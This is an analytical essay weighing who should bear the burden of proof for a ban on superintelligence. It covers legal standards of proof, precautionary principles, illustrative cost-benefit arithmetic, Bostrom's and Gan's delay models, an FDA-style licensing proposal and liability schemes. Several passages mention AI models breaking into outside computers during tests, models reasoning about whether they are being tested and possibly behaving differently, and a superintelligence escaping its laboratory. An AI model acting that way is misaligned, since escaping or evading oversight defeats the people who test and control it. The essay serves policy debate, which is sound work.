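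Courts divide the burden of proof into a burden of production, the duty to bring enough evidence for the court to consider a claim at all, and a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince whoever decides. How convincing the evidence must be depends on the kind of case. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some more serious civil cases, such as those to end a parent's rights, require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

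Standards of proof differ because some mistakes are worse than others. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is exactly ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above ten in eleven, or about 91%. The same calculation gives a very different threshold for a ban on superintelligence, where the possible mistakes would do different amounts of harm.

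Supporters of a ban have met the equivalent of a burden of production, because the warnings from company leaders and the break-ins of 2026 are enough evidence to justify considering a ban. Whether they have also met the burden of persuasion depends on the standard of proof, which nobody has set.

### Politics has no judge to assign the burden

The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick recognized in 1884 that a court can assign burdens of proof because it has authority over both parties, but that most arguments take place where no such authority exists. In Godden and Walton's account of his view, the only penalty for putting the burden on the wrong side is that the claim goes untested and the audience stays unconvinced. Sidgwick thought that asking an opponent for proof was like asking for a favor.

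A bill fails unless enough members of the legislature vote for it, so in that sense the supporters of a ban already bear a burden. But each member still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and no judge can overrule that decision.

Kauffeld points out that people often owe reasons even when nothing is presumed against them. A committee may have to justify its recommendation even though no rival recommendation is presumed to be right. People also take on a duty to give reasons when they make a proposal, and a company that proposes to build superintelligence has made one just as much as a senator who proposes to forbid it. Godden and Walton distinguish the burden for an overall case from the burden for a single claim within it. The supporter of a ban has to show that the ban is worth having, while Ball takes on a smaller burden when he claims that people would notice trouble in time.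 Much of the quarrel over who has "the" burden goes away once both sides accept that each has something to prove, but a government still has to decide what to do while the answers are incomplete.

### Precautionary and proactionary rules

The precautionary principle is one attempt at a general answer. Under a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They may still decline to act for other reasons. The strong version keeps an activity illegal until its promoters show that it is safe, as drug companies must for new medicines.

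Writers on AI sometimes treat the two versions of the principle as one. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) quotes a wording close to Rio's as the principle's "strongest formulation" and concludes that the burden should move to those who want to build general AI. That conclusion requires the strong version, because the quoted wording does not specify who has to prove anything. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of international law, distinguishes them. Its strong reading moves the burden to AI developers, who ought to understand their products' dangers best. Its weaker reading allows states to restrict AI before the science is certain but doesn't require them to.

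The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal. He thought people find the principle helpful only because they look at some risks and overlook the rest. A ban on superintelligence carries risks too, since it might push the work into secret military programs or delay a cure for a disease. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a related "evidence dilemma", in which precautions taken early rest on little evidence and so are more likely to backfire. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the problem is real. It puts off work on some risks until there is more evidence, because it expects AI to advance without large jumps and people to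 see each danger coming. That is sensible if progress is smooth, but people who fear recursive self-improvement dispute that it will be.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, proposed a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under certain conditions:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
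- The other options could end in something unacceptable.

Gardiner counts only realistic outcomes, so a far-fetched fear can't trigger the rule. Most decisions don't meet its conditions, so the rule avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes.

The choice about superintelligence easily meets Gardiner's condition on probabilities, and extinction is unacceptable if it is a realistic outcome at all. The condition on gains is harder to meet. Whether superintelligence arrives next year or in fifteen years may matter little to a healthy 25-year-old, but it will matter a great deal to someone with terminal cancer. The ban's own worst outcome also has to be better than extinction, and people who expect a ban to end in a global dictatorship may not accept that it is. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a temporary ban more strongly than a permanent one, which would give up the gains altogether.

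Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the extropian movement, which championed radical technological progress, proposed a proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an innovation and insisted that they count the opportunities the restriction would destroy. Counting lost opportunities is his best point, because people who die for lack of a drug that nobody developed are easier to overlook than people injured by an existing one. But his presumption in favor of trying things suits technologies whose damage people can repair, and it is weakest where a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

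Both principles let one side win before anybody looks at the evidence. Some people would rather drop the talk of burdens and have everyone state a probability and give reasons for it. Alexander demands this of his opponents, and it does stop either side from winning by default. But a probability isn't enough to decide on a law, because two people could agree that the risk is 5% and still vote differently on a ban if they disagree about how serious the ban's downsides would be.

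### Arguing from what nobody knows

An argument from ignorance treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it. Walton's *Burden of Proof* examines how this fallacy relates to burdens of proof. An acquittal for lack of evidence closely resembles the fallacy but differs from it, because the court is deciding how to treat the defendant without establishing that he is innocent.

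The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case for going ahead with AI without knowing its consequences. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) writes that nobody knew at the start what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that arguing at length makes people too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future. In a podcast episode announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen put the burden of proof on those who worry about AI. He argued that they need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom and strengthen the state over an uncertain risk.

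Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried several readings of it, using the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

Cowen may mean that no invention has yet wiped out humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. Alexander answers that nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and that a different comparison gives the opposite result, since each time human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, the older one disappeared. Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities. But the aliens could also be missionaries, traders, scientists or long dead, and listing more possibilities doesn't make anyone safer. The last possible reading is that an unproven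 danger counts as zero. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between people, when there was no evidence against it either.

He is right about all of these, but wrong to write that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. As his own starship example shows, the number of possibilities depends on how one divides them up, so ignorance doesn't support a middling number any more than a low one. Cowen has a similar problem, because he says nobody can forecast AI's effects, yet he expects the good ones to outweigh the bad considerably.

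Alexander's reply doesn't address Cowen's better argument, which is that there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. In his view, the quiet decades that most Americans have known, with little radical technology and no serious rival abroad, were ending anyway, so people who turn down AI would still face upheaval, but without AI's help in dealing with it.

### Which option is the status quo

If the presumption favors what already exists, each side can describe the status quo in a way that suits its case. Legally, the status quo is that any company may try to build a superintelligence. Physically, it is that nobody has one, and creating one would be among the largest changes people have ever made. Someone who takes the status quo to be the direction in which things are moving will say that companies are already on their way and a ban would interrupt them.

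Two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposed a check on such habits in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Suppose someone thinks that it would be bad to increase some quantity. Ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If the answer is yes both times, the person has to explain why the present amount happens to be best, and otherwise we should suspect a bias toward the familiar. (The test is itself a rule about the burden of proof.)

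For example, someone who opposes both slowing AI development and deliberately speeding it up has to explain why investors, chip supplies and rivalry between companies have together produced about the right pace. That might be true, but it would be quite a coincidence. The test poses no problem for a supporter of a ban who would welcome any slowing, or for an enthusiast who wants to go faster.

One can also apply the reversal test to the ban's supporters by asking whether they would abolish a superintelligence that already existed and was safely curing diseases. Most would presumably say no, and that the danger lies in the transition. Bostrom and Ord accept transition risks as a legitimate reason to keep the status quo. So the test exposes an unexamined preference for the present, but it can't show that the transition is worth its risk, which requires comparing the harms of each choice.

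### A rule that compares costs

A ban is worth having when

(risk without the ban − risk with it) × loss > cost of delay + the ban's own harms.

The inputs below are illustrations, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the risk is that everyone alive dies, about 8.2 billion people, and that a ban halves this risk. Suppose also that a working superintelligence would prevent a tenth of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, so each year of delay means 6.2 million deaths that it would have prevented. The ban's own harms are set at zero for now.

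If the risk is 10%, the ban lowers it by five percentage points, which saves 410 million lives on average. Dividing that by 6.2 million gives a break-even delay of about 66 years. If the risk is 0.01%, roughly the figure Ball gave Tegmark, the ban saves 410,000 lives on average and the break-even delay is about 24 days.

The rule can also be used in reverse to find how much risk would justify a ban of a given length. With these inputs, a one-year ban is justified if the risk is above about 0.15%, and a ten-year ban if it is above about 1.5%. Both thresholds are far below any standard a court would use to convict. Someone who required Blackstone's 91% before accepting a one-year ban would have to believe that a year's delay would result in about 3.7 billion deaths.

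| What changes | Break-even delay if the risk is 10% | Break-even delay if the risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the case above) | 66 years | 24 days |
| The ban cuts the risk by a tenth instead of half | 13 years | 5 days |
| Superintelligence would prevent every death | 6.6 years | 2.4 days |
| The ban itself costs a million lives | 66 years, less two months | The ban never pays |
| Ten future people count for each living person | About 730 years | About 9 months |

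These are the longest delays at which a ban is still better than no ban, not recommended lengths. If a ban could halve the risk in five years, it should not last 66, because by then most of the people it was meant to protect would have died of other causes. The rule also counts lives rather than years of life, so an 80-year-old's death weighs as much as a child's.

A permanent ban is hard to justify by this arithmetic if only the living count. Even if it completely removed a 10% risk, it would save an expected 820 million lives, and the lives lost each year because of the ban would add up to more than that after about 132 years. Justifying a permanent ban requires a higher estimate of the risk, a lower estimate of the benefits, or concern for people who don't exist yet.

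Counting future people can outweigh every other consideration. Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, as Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!* That implies a future worth at least ten quadrillion lives. With that figure in the rule, even a 0.01% risk justifies a delay of about 80,000 years. The rule would also justify a one-year ban on anything with about a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, which is hard to take seriously as a way to make law. Häggström, a strong critic of the race to superintelligence, was himself uneasy about politicians using Bostrom's figure. With stakes this high, small extinction risks from the ban itself matter just as much. If superintelligence could prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, a ban has to lower the total risk of extinction,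 not only the risk from AI.

The harms of a ban weaken the case for it most when the risk from AI is small. A 1% chance that enforcement leads to a war killing 100 million people amounts to one million expected deaths. If the risk from AI is 10%, those deaths shorten the break-even delay by about two months. If the risk is 0.01%, they outweigh the ban's whole benefit, and even a one-day ban isn't worth having.

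Other harms affect the left side of the rule. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that computer chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended, and people would have had no practice with weaker systems. Less scrupulous developers might also continue the work. If effects like these left the risk higher than before, a ban of any length would be unjustified, and the case against it would be stronger the greater the danger. Whether a ban would lower the risk therefore matters more to the debate than the exact size of the risk.

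### What a delay has to buy

The illustration assumed that a ban halves the risk. But if researchers learn nothing during the ban, people face the same danger when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models this problem. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. A regulator wants to promise both that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, since a rival could catch up in that time.

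Without protection, the final model in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the research takes at least 17 months. The whole program can last no more than 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit.

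Under one policy that can keep both, the company does only safety work at first and then follows its original path of development. Because computing power grows in the meantime, the company can later keep its original pace with a smaller share of its computing power and use the rest for safety work. In one version, the calculated chance of an irreversible loss of control is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so the result illustrates how a delay could be worthwhile but doesn't estimate the actual danger. Gan says that nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety.

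This matters for how legislators write a ban. Stopping work on stronger AI models might lower the risk a good deal if the ban also moved the researchers and computers to safety research, but might only postpone the risk if it left them idle. A ban on new AI models also does nothing about the danger from those that companies already run, which continues through a pause in Gan's model.

### The case that delay is costly

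Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI, so his 2026 paper surprised many of them. He compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without an operation and may die during it, and he thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette. He writes that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse aging.

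His simplest model compares life expectancies. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Then building it at once raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%.

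*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then calculates the best delay when the risk falls over time, under a range of assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. The best delay is longest when safety work reduces the risk slowly but still fast enough to justify waiting, because faster progress makes a long delay unnecessary.

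Some of these answers are sensitive to the model's assumptions. With a 95% risk and no progress on safety, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. Discounting the future by 3% a year, a common rate in economics, changes the best choice to never launching. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers.

Bostrom's death rate also overstates the harm of short delays. To give people 40 more years on average, his model has 2.5% of them die each year. The actual rate is about 0.76%, or 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people. The higher rate is more reasonable over a long wait, because the people now alive will grow old, but over a few years it more than triples the number of deaths attributed to delay. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, launching at once is best under Bostrom's formula, but with the actual death rate the best choice is to wait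 nearly five years.

Bostrom does favor some delay. He would move quickly until human-level AI exists, then pause for months or a few years, because researchers could learn most from studying the real system. A ban on development would stop them before they had that system to study. But his advice assumes the danger starts when somebody deploys the system. AI models have already broken into outside computers during tests, and Gan's model includes a separate danger from training each stronger AI system. If a superintelligence could escape the laboratory, a pause before release would come too late.

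Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only people alive now, but Häggström also thinks he should answer for publishing this calculation first and leaving future generations for later. Häggström doubts, too, that people want what the model maximizes. He suggests that if ordinary people were asked what chance of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they wouldn't say 95% or 20%, or even 1%. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree, which is close to the second condition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

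The objection about consent exposes a weakness in the comparison with surgery. A heart patient chooses for himself, and other people live on if the operation fails, whereas superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including healthy children and people who had refused. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from haste, and he argues that policy should perhaps give their interests extra weight. That is a serious point against comfortable people who would happily wait, but it doesn't give anyone the right to accept the risk on behalf of the rest. Bostrom also says that his models imply no particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

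An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), considered humanity as a whole and reached a milder version of the same conclusion. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still greater risks, which is a reason to be wary of letting the builders decide how much risk to take.

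### The case that the benefits are overrated

All these losses from delay depend on what superintelligence would do for people. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, argues that enthusiasts have hardly explained this. They list problems such as poverty and climate change, then assume that enough intelligence would solve them. But a system that was excellent at calculation might be poor at what a given problem requires. A system with every possible ability might need so much computing power and time that its answers came too late. The chapter concludes that the possible benefits don't justify substantial risks.

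The chapter relies on the failures of the AI systems of its day and expresses doubt that superintelligence is near, a doubt that the mathematical results of 2026 make harder to hold. Its question about how intelligence turns into benefits has held up better. Ball argues that the need for slow and costly experiments would keep a superintelligence from taking over the world. If so, the same need would slow the search for a cure for aging. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI just below the human level, whose medical discoveries would still have to go through long clinical trials and then reach the whole world.

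The number of deaths a ban would fail to prevent also depends on what it leaves legal. If researchers may still use specialized AI to design drugs, the ban gives up only the lives that superintelligence would have saved beyond those saved by specialized AI. That is a reason to assume that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of deaths rather than all of them, though the true share could be higher or lower. If the share were a hundredth, a year of delay would mean 620,000 deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, and the break-even delay at a 0.01% risk would grow from 24 days to about eight months.

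## Whether builders must show safety or opponents must show danger

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark put the burden of proof on the companies. He said the United States has "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence", while makers of drugs, cars and aircraft must convince independent scientists that their products are safe enough. He wants the same rule for AI developers. Ball answered that every top-down system of regulation carries "a high burden of proof" of its own. He would let companies release new technology unless they behave recklessly or with gross negligence, let the courts deal with the first harms, and write standards once people have some experience.

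The choice between these rules matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Ball said he would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry much about the outcome because he expected all nine justices to vote no. Under Tegmark's rule, the justices would instead vote on whether the company had shown that its model would not take over. A justice with no idea would have to vote no in either case, which would allow the model's release under Ball's question but block it under Tegmark's.

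### An "FDA for AI"

Tegmark bases his proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Lawmakers would list the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make a biological weapon. A company would estimate how likely its system was to cause each harm and submit the evidence to experts with no financial stake, who would approve the system or send it back. Tegmark would be happy to start by requiring only a quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government. He also expects the need for approval to make companies spend more on safety. By his estimate, AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on it, much less than drug companies spend on trials, because they don't have to prove a model is safe before selling it.

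Ball pointed out that this is a licensing system rather than a ban, and Tegmark more or less agreed. The Trump administration considered something similar in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible security check for new models to drug approval, according to Enterprise DNA's *White House Eyes Mandatory AI Model Vetting, FDA-Style*. But the executive order President Trump signed on June 2 made the checks voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the government would get access to models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the most important clause is the one stating that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

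Other American proposals place the burden in different ways:

- The bill from Sanders and Casar puts it on builders. Companies would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI, as Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports.
- A 2025 Senate bill would make federal testing of the most powerful models mandatory, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).
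- Anthropic's reported draft bill would let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That puts most of the burden on the government.
- Laws in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Companies have to disclose what they do about risk, which is easier than proving that the risk is low.

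Small changes in wording can also shift the burden of proof. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. A later draft required only "reasonable care", which a Lawfare podcast described as a move toward ordinary liability. A developer has to give assurance in advance, while a court usually judges care after something has gone wrong.

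### What happened with thalidomide

Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, which he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The American figure was 17, compared with more than 2,500 in Germany, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). BBVA OpenMind's *Frances Oldham Kelsey, the Heroine Who Blocked Thalidomide* (2023) puts the worldwide total at more than 10,000 babies, about a tenth of Tegmark's number, half of whom died. It also reports that companies sold the drug in 46 countries. The United States was not one of them, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve it.

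The actual history supports Tegmark's point better than his version does. According to an FDA historian interviewed by The World (2013), American law already required the manufacturer to prove that the drug was safe before selling it, so Kelsey did not have to show that thalidomide was dangerous. When she began her review in September 1960, its effect on unborn children was not yet known. The FDA says she refused to approve it because the company's evidence was inadequate. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects. If the law had required Kelsey to prove harm, American pharmacies would probably have been selling thalidomide by then.

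The story also shows that automatic approval and exemptions for testing can weaken such a rule. Approval became automatic after 60 days unless the reviewer objected, according to Famous Scientists, so Kelsey had to keep sending the application back. The company could also give the drug to American women in trials without FDA approval, a gap that Congress narrowed in 1962. A check that applied only before release would leave a similar gap for AI, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

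A bigger difference is that the decisive evidence came from countries that had already sold the drug, so Kelsey could wait for it while Americans stayed safe. If one country lost control of a superintelligence, the others could not stay safe while they learned from what happened.

Ball complained that the FDA preserves old assumptions. He said it tests drugs on large groups as if a disease were the same in everybody, which suits neither modern biology nor treatments made for one patient. The people who run the trials also have an interest in keeping them. But when Tegmark asked whether the country would be better off without the agency, Ball called for deep reform, not abolition. His criticism is a good reason to design an AI regulator that can change its methods, but a weaker reason to have no regulator. Some supporters of a ban also dislike the FDA model. The host of the podcast The Cognitive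 Revolution, which rebroadcast the debate in its episode *Superintelligence*, signed the Statement but would accept an FDA-like regulator only reluctantly.

### Aircraft, reactors and pathogens

Ball said that the Federal Aviation Administration checks positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and about how suppliers manage risk. It does not ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will not crash. Tegmark replied that the government wants to know the overall result, such as how many hours a plane flies before something fails.

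American aviation regulators check an aircraft's components and also certify the whole design after flight tests. For an airliner, any system failure that would cause a crash has to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this probability because they know how often parts fail and how the parts connect. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the billions of weights in an AI model.

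Tegmark also said that before a company can start building a reactor, the law requires it to show that the reactor would melt down less than once in 10,000 years. In the United States, that figure is a benchmark in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, not a limit set by statute. Many licensing rules instead require particular safeguards, but companies seeking approval for newer designs do have to submit a risk calculation. Their engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, then trace the further failures that would have to follow to cause a meltdown and combine the probabilities.

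The benchmark applies to each reactor separately. If 400 reactors only just met it, one would melt down about every 25 years. People might tolerate that because most of the world survives a meltdown. An AI system with the same yearly chance of killing everyone would have about a 1% chance of doing so over a century. Regulators could therefore use the same method for AI, but not the same number.

Research on dangerous pathogens is the closest comparison for a ban, because the rules for it apply to the research itself and not only to a finished product. Tegmark compared recursive self-improvement to "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists may make a virus more dangerous to study it. He asked why a biologist needs approval for that research when an AI company needs none for its own.

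The American rules for pathogens are looser than he implied. The biosafety levels he mentioned come from official guidance, which laboratories follow largely as a condition of their funding. A 2025 executive order stopped federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work but did not make the work a crime. Separate laws do require laboratories to register before holding certain pathogens, such as Ebola.

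Ball replied that governments can hardly control information, so they should guard the points where people could use it to cause physical harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to build a pathogen. Ball worked on policies of this kind in the Trump administration. This is sensible protection against a terrorist who gets instructions from a chatbot but still needs the materials. It would do much less about a system that escaped its developer's control and acted through computers or through people it had persuaded.

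### Proving a negative and limiting a risk

Nobody can prove that an AI system will never cause a catastrophe, and Ball is right that regulators don't usually ask for that kind of proof. But a company can show that a risk is below a limit without showing that it is zero.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of other runs, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ruling out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence requires this chance to be 5% or less, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a company therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. That much testing is feasible for many products, but if people used the system a billion times a day, the limit would still allow up to 100,000 failures daily.

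The calculation works only if the tests resemble real use and somebody can still record a failure after it happens. An advanced AI could break both conditions. Some models already generate reasoning about whether they are being tested, so they might behave differently in 30,000 tests than in real use. And a single real loss of control could leave nobody able to record it or run another test. Testing alone can't show that such a risk is low enough, so a developer would also need an argument about how the system works and what would stop it.

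### What a safety case would have to contain

Engineers call such an argument a safety case when the developer sets it out in a structured form, supports each step with evidence, and concludes that the system's risks are acceptably low. For a general AI system it would need at least these parts:

1. A description of the system, including its access to the internet, money, laboratories and its own code.
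2. A list of unacceptable outcomes, with a limit on the probability of each.
3. Evidence for each outcome that the system is unable to cause it, that safeguards would stop the system if it tried, or that it would not try.
4. Signs that would show the argument has failed, and a plan for shutting the system down in time.
5. A review by outsiders who have tried to break the argument.

Showing that even present AI systems are safe is hard because they have so many uses. An airliner has one main job and a known range of speeds and altitudes, but people use the same AI model for law, chemistry and programming. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a model used to discover drugs can also help someone develop dangerous compounds.

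Ball thinks that a regulator for such systems would have to be either very broad or very narrow, and that democratic politics would make it broad. He expects people to add demands such as a promise that the model will not destroy jobs. Tegmark's single requirement would avoid the problem at first, but he can't guarantee that later lawmakers would keep the list short. (The Cato Institute (2026) also fears that the agency would punish companies the government dislikes, which is a question about who gains power.)

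Nobody could honestly complete a safety case for superintelligence today, because no developer could satisfy part 3. A developer could not plausibly argue that the system was unable to cause a disaster, because by definition it would be better than any human at hacking and persuasion. Safeguards would have to hold against a system more capable than the people who designed them, and the supervision plan that Tegmark studied usually failed even in theory. To show that the system would not try to cause a disaster, the developer would need a reliable way to determine its goals, and researchers do not have one.

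### When "show it is safe first" amounts to a ban

A rule that requires proof of safety therefore bans superintelligence until somebody finds a way to prove it safe. The rule comes close to the Statement's first condition but leaves out the second, public support.

If developers must prove that their models are safe, the standard of proof determines what the rule would ban besides superintelligence. If regulators demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt that a model could do no serious harm, they would probably have to ban today's models too. If they accepted extensive paperwork as proof, large companies could hire people to write it without making anyone much safer. The rule is therefore incomplete until it specifies what developers must show and how convincingly.

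Critics can fairly call this rule a ban in disguise, at least for superintelligence, but that is a weak objection if the system really is too dangerous to build without a method. Ball objects more persuasively that the rule might prevent people from finding such a method. He told Tegmark that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and have to build at least large parts of it in a restricted setting.

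Drug regulators face the same difficulty, because only a trial in people can show what a drug does to people. They allow a small trial first and larger ones if it goes well. AI regulators could similarly require a new safety case before each more capable model. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a skeptic of new regulation, thinks a related rule would be more practical than a pause on recursive self-improvement. It would require laboratories to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. He also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model had passed. Even if those questions have good answers, testing in stages is safe only while people can recover from a failed trial.

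### Why liability is not enough, and what Ball proposes

As Ball conceded, lawsuits fail if nobody survives or if the damage exceeds a company's assets. The threat of a lawsuit also does less to make companies careful beforehand, because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion. Liability gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. An insurer couldn't make up the difference, since no insurer has $100 trillion either.

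Ball is just as skeptical about suing people who misuse AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he joked about taking Al-Qaeda to court over a pandemic and said AI companies also have to reduce the risks that experts already discuss.

Ball gave a fuller answer before the debate in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues there that liability is a poor way to govern the development of the most advanced AI, even when the damages can be paid. Judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first standards, and one bad ruling could set the industry back by months. He writes that only about half of the money from injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccines. He also thinks it unreasonable to hold the maker of a general technology responsible for everything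 its customers do, since nobody sues the electricity company over a crime committed with a computer.

Ball's alternative is voluntary certification:

- A government commission licenses several private bodies, which publish safety and security standards.
- A developer that chooses to join has an audit every year.
- In return, people injured by a customer's misuse of the model can't sue the developer.
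- The developer loses that protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
- If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can revoke the body's license, and every company the body certified loses its protection.

The last rule is clever because it gives companies a reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball prefers private bodies because government agencies are slow to adopt new technology and often short of money. Stout (2026) examines a similar scheme in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* and is unconvinced. The companies would pay the verifiers that assess them, much as banks and other borrowers paid credit-rating agencies. The verifiers would also need power to compel disclosure, so the state would still be heavily involved.

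Ball's scheme has a more basic weakness for superintelligence: it rewards companies for joining by protecting them from lawsuits, but they have too little reason to fear lawsuits over the largest disasters. A reckless developer could also decline to join. The protection covers misuse by customers, and Ball agrees that a company should remain liable if its model escapes during a test and starts defrauding people. That is fair, but it leaves loss of control to the kind of lawsuit that he concedes would fail in the worst case. His scheme could still improve ordinary safety a good deal, and auditors could examine how a company tries to control its models.

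### Whether opponents must explain how extinction would happen

Ball, in turn, told Tegmark that he had not seen persuasive evidence of how, mechanically, AI would cause extinction. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes the risk seriously but still thinks it is reasonable to ask for a detailed argument. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could sustain a chain reaction and why it would explode, rather than asking him to trust their intuition.

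But Nielsen gives three reasons why a similar argument about superintelligence is hard to make. If people can describe a route to extinction today, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence. If an argument is convincing enough, people will probably act on it and prevent the disaster, so the prediction will not come true. And anyone who works out a practical way to kill everybody has good reason not to publish it.

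Nielsen's first reason is a fair answer to critics who dismiss each scenario because people could block that route. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But the beginner knows from thousands of earlier games that champions win, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. His reasons explain why evidence may be missing, but they don't supply it. Someone could use the same reasons to defend a fear of almost any unknown technology.

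Ball's demand treats showing that something is dangerous and explaining how it causes harm as the same task, but the history of thalidomide shows that they are separate. Kelsey did not have to explain how the drug would damage a fetus, and scientists identified its main target in the body only in 2010. Doctors accepted that it was dangerous because they could count the injured babies. A good record of harm can make up for an unknown mechanism, but supporters of a ban have no record of extinction, so they need to explain more than a doctor in 1961 did. They should be able to say why a system would act against people, how it would get money and physical help, and why people would fail to stop it, but they should not have to name the exact weapon. Reactor regulators require the company to show what would happen if a valve failed, without requiring the plant's critics to predict which one will.

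### Whether each side accepts its own standard

Tegmark would make a company list its product's side effects, estimate how likely they are and persuade experts with no stake in the result. He offered no such estimate for the side effects of a ban, such as pushing research into secret programs or leaving a government monopoly in charge of the technology. Ball raised the danger of a monopoly in his opening statement and remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself. A regulator who applied Tegmark's rule to the ban would require more evidence and would probably also ask him about the thalidomide figures.

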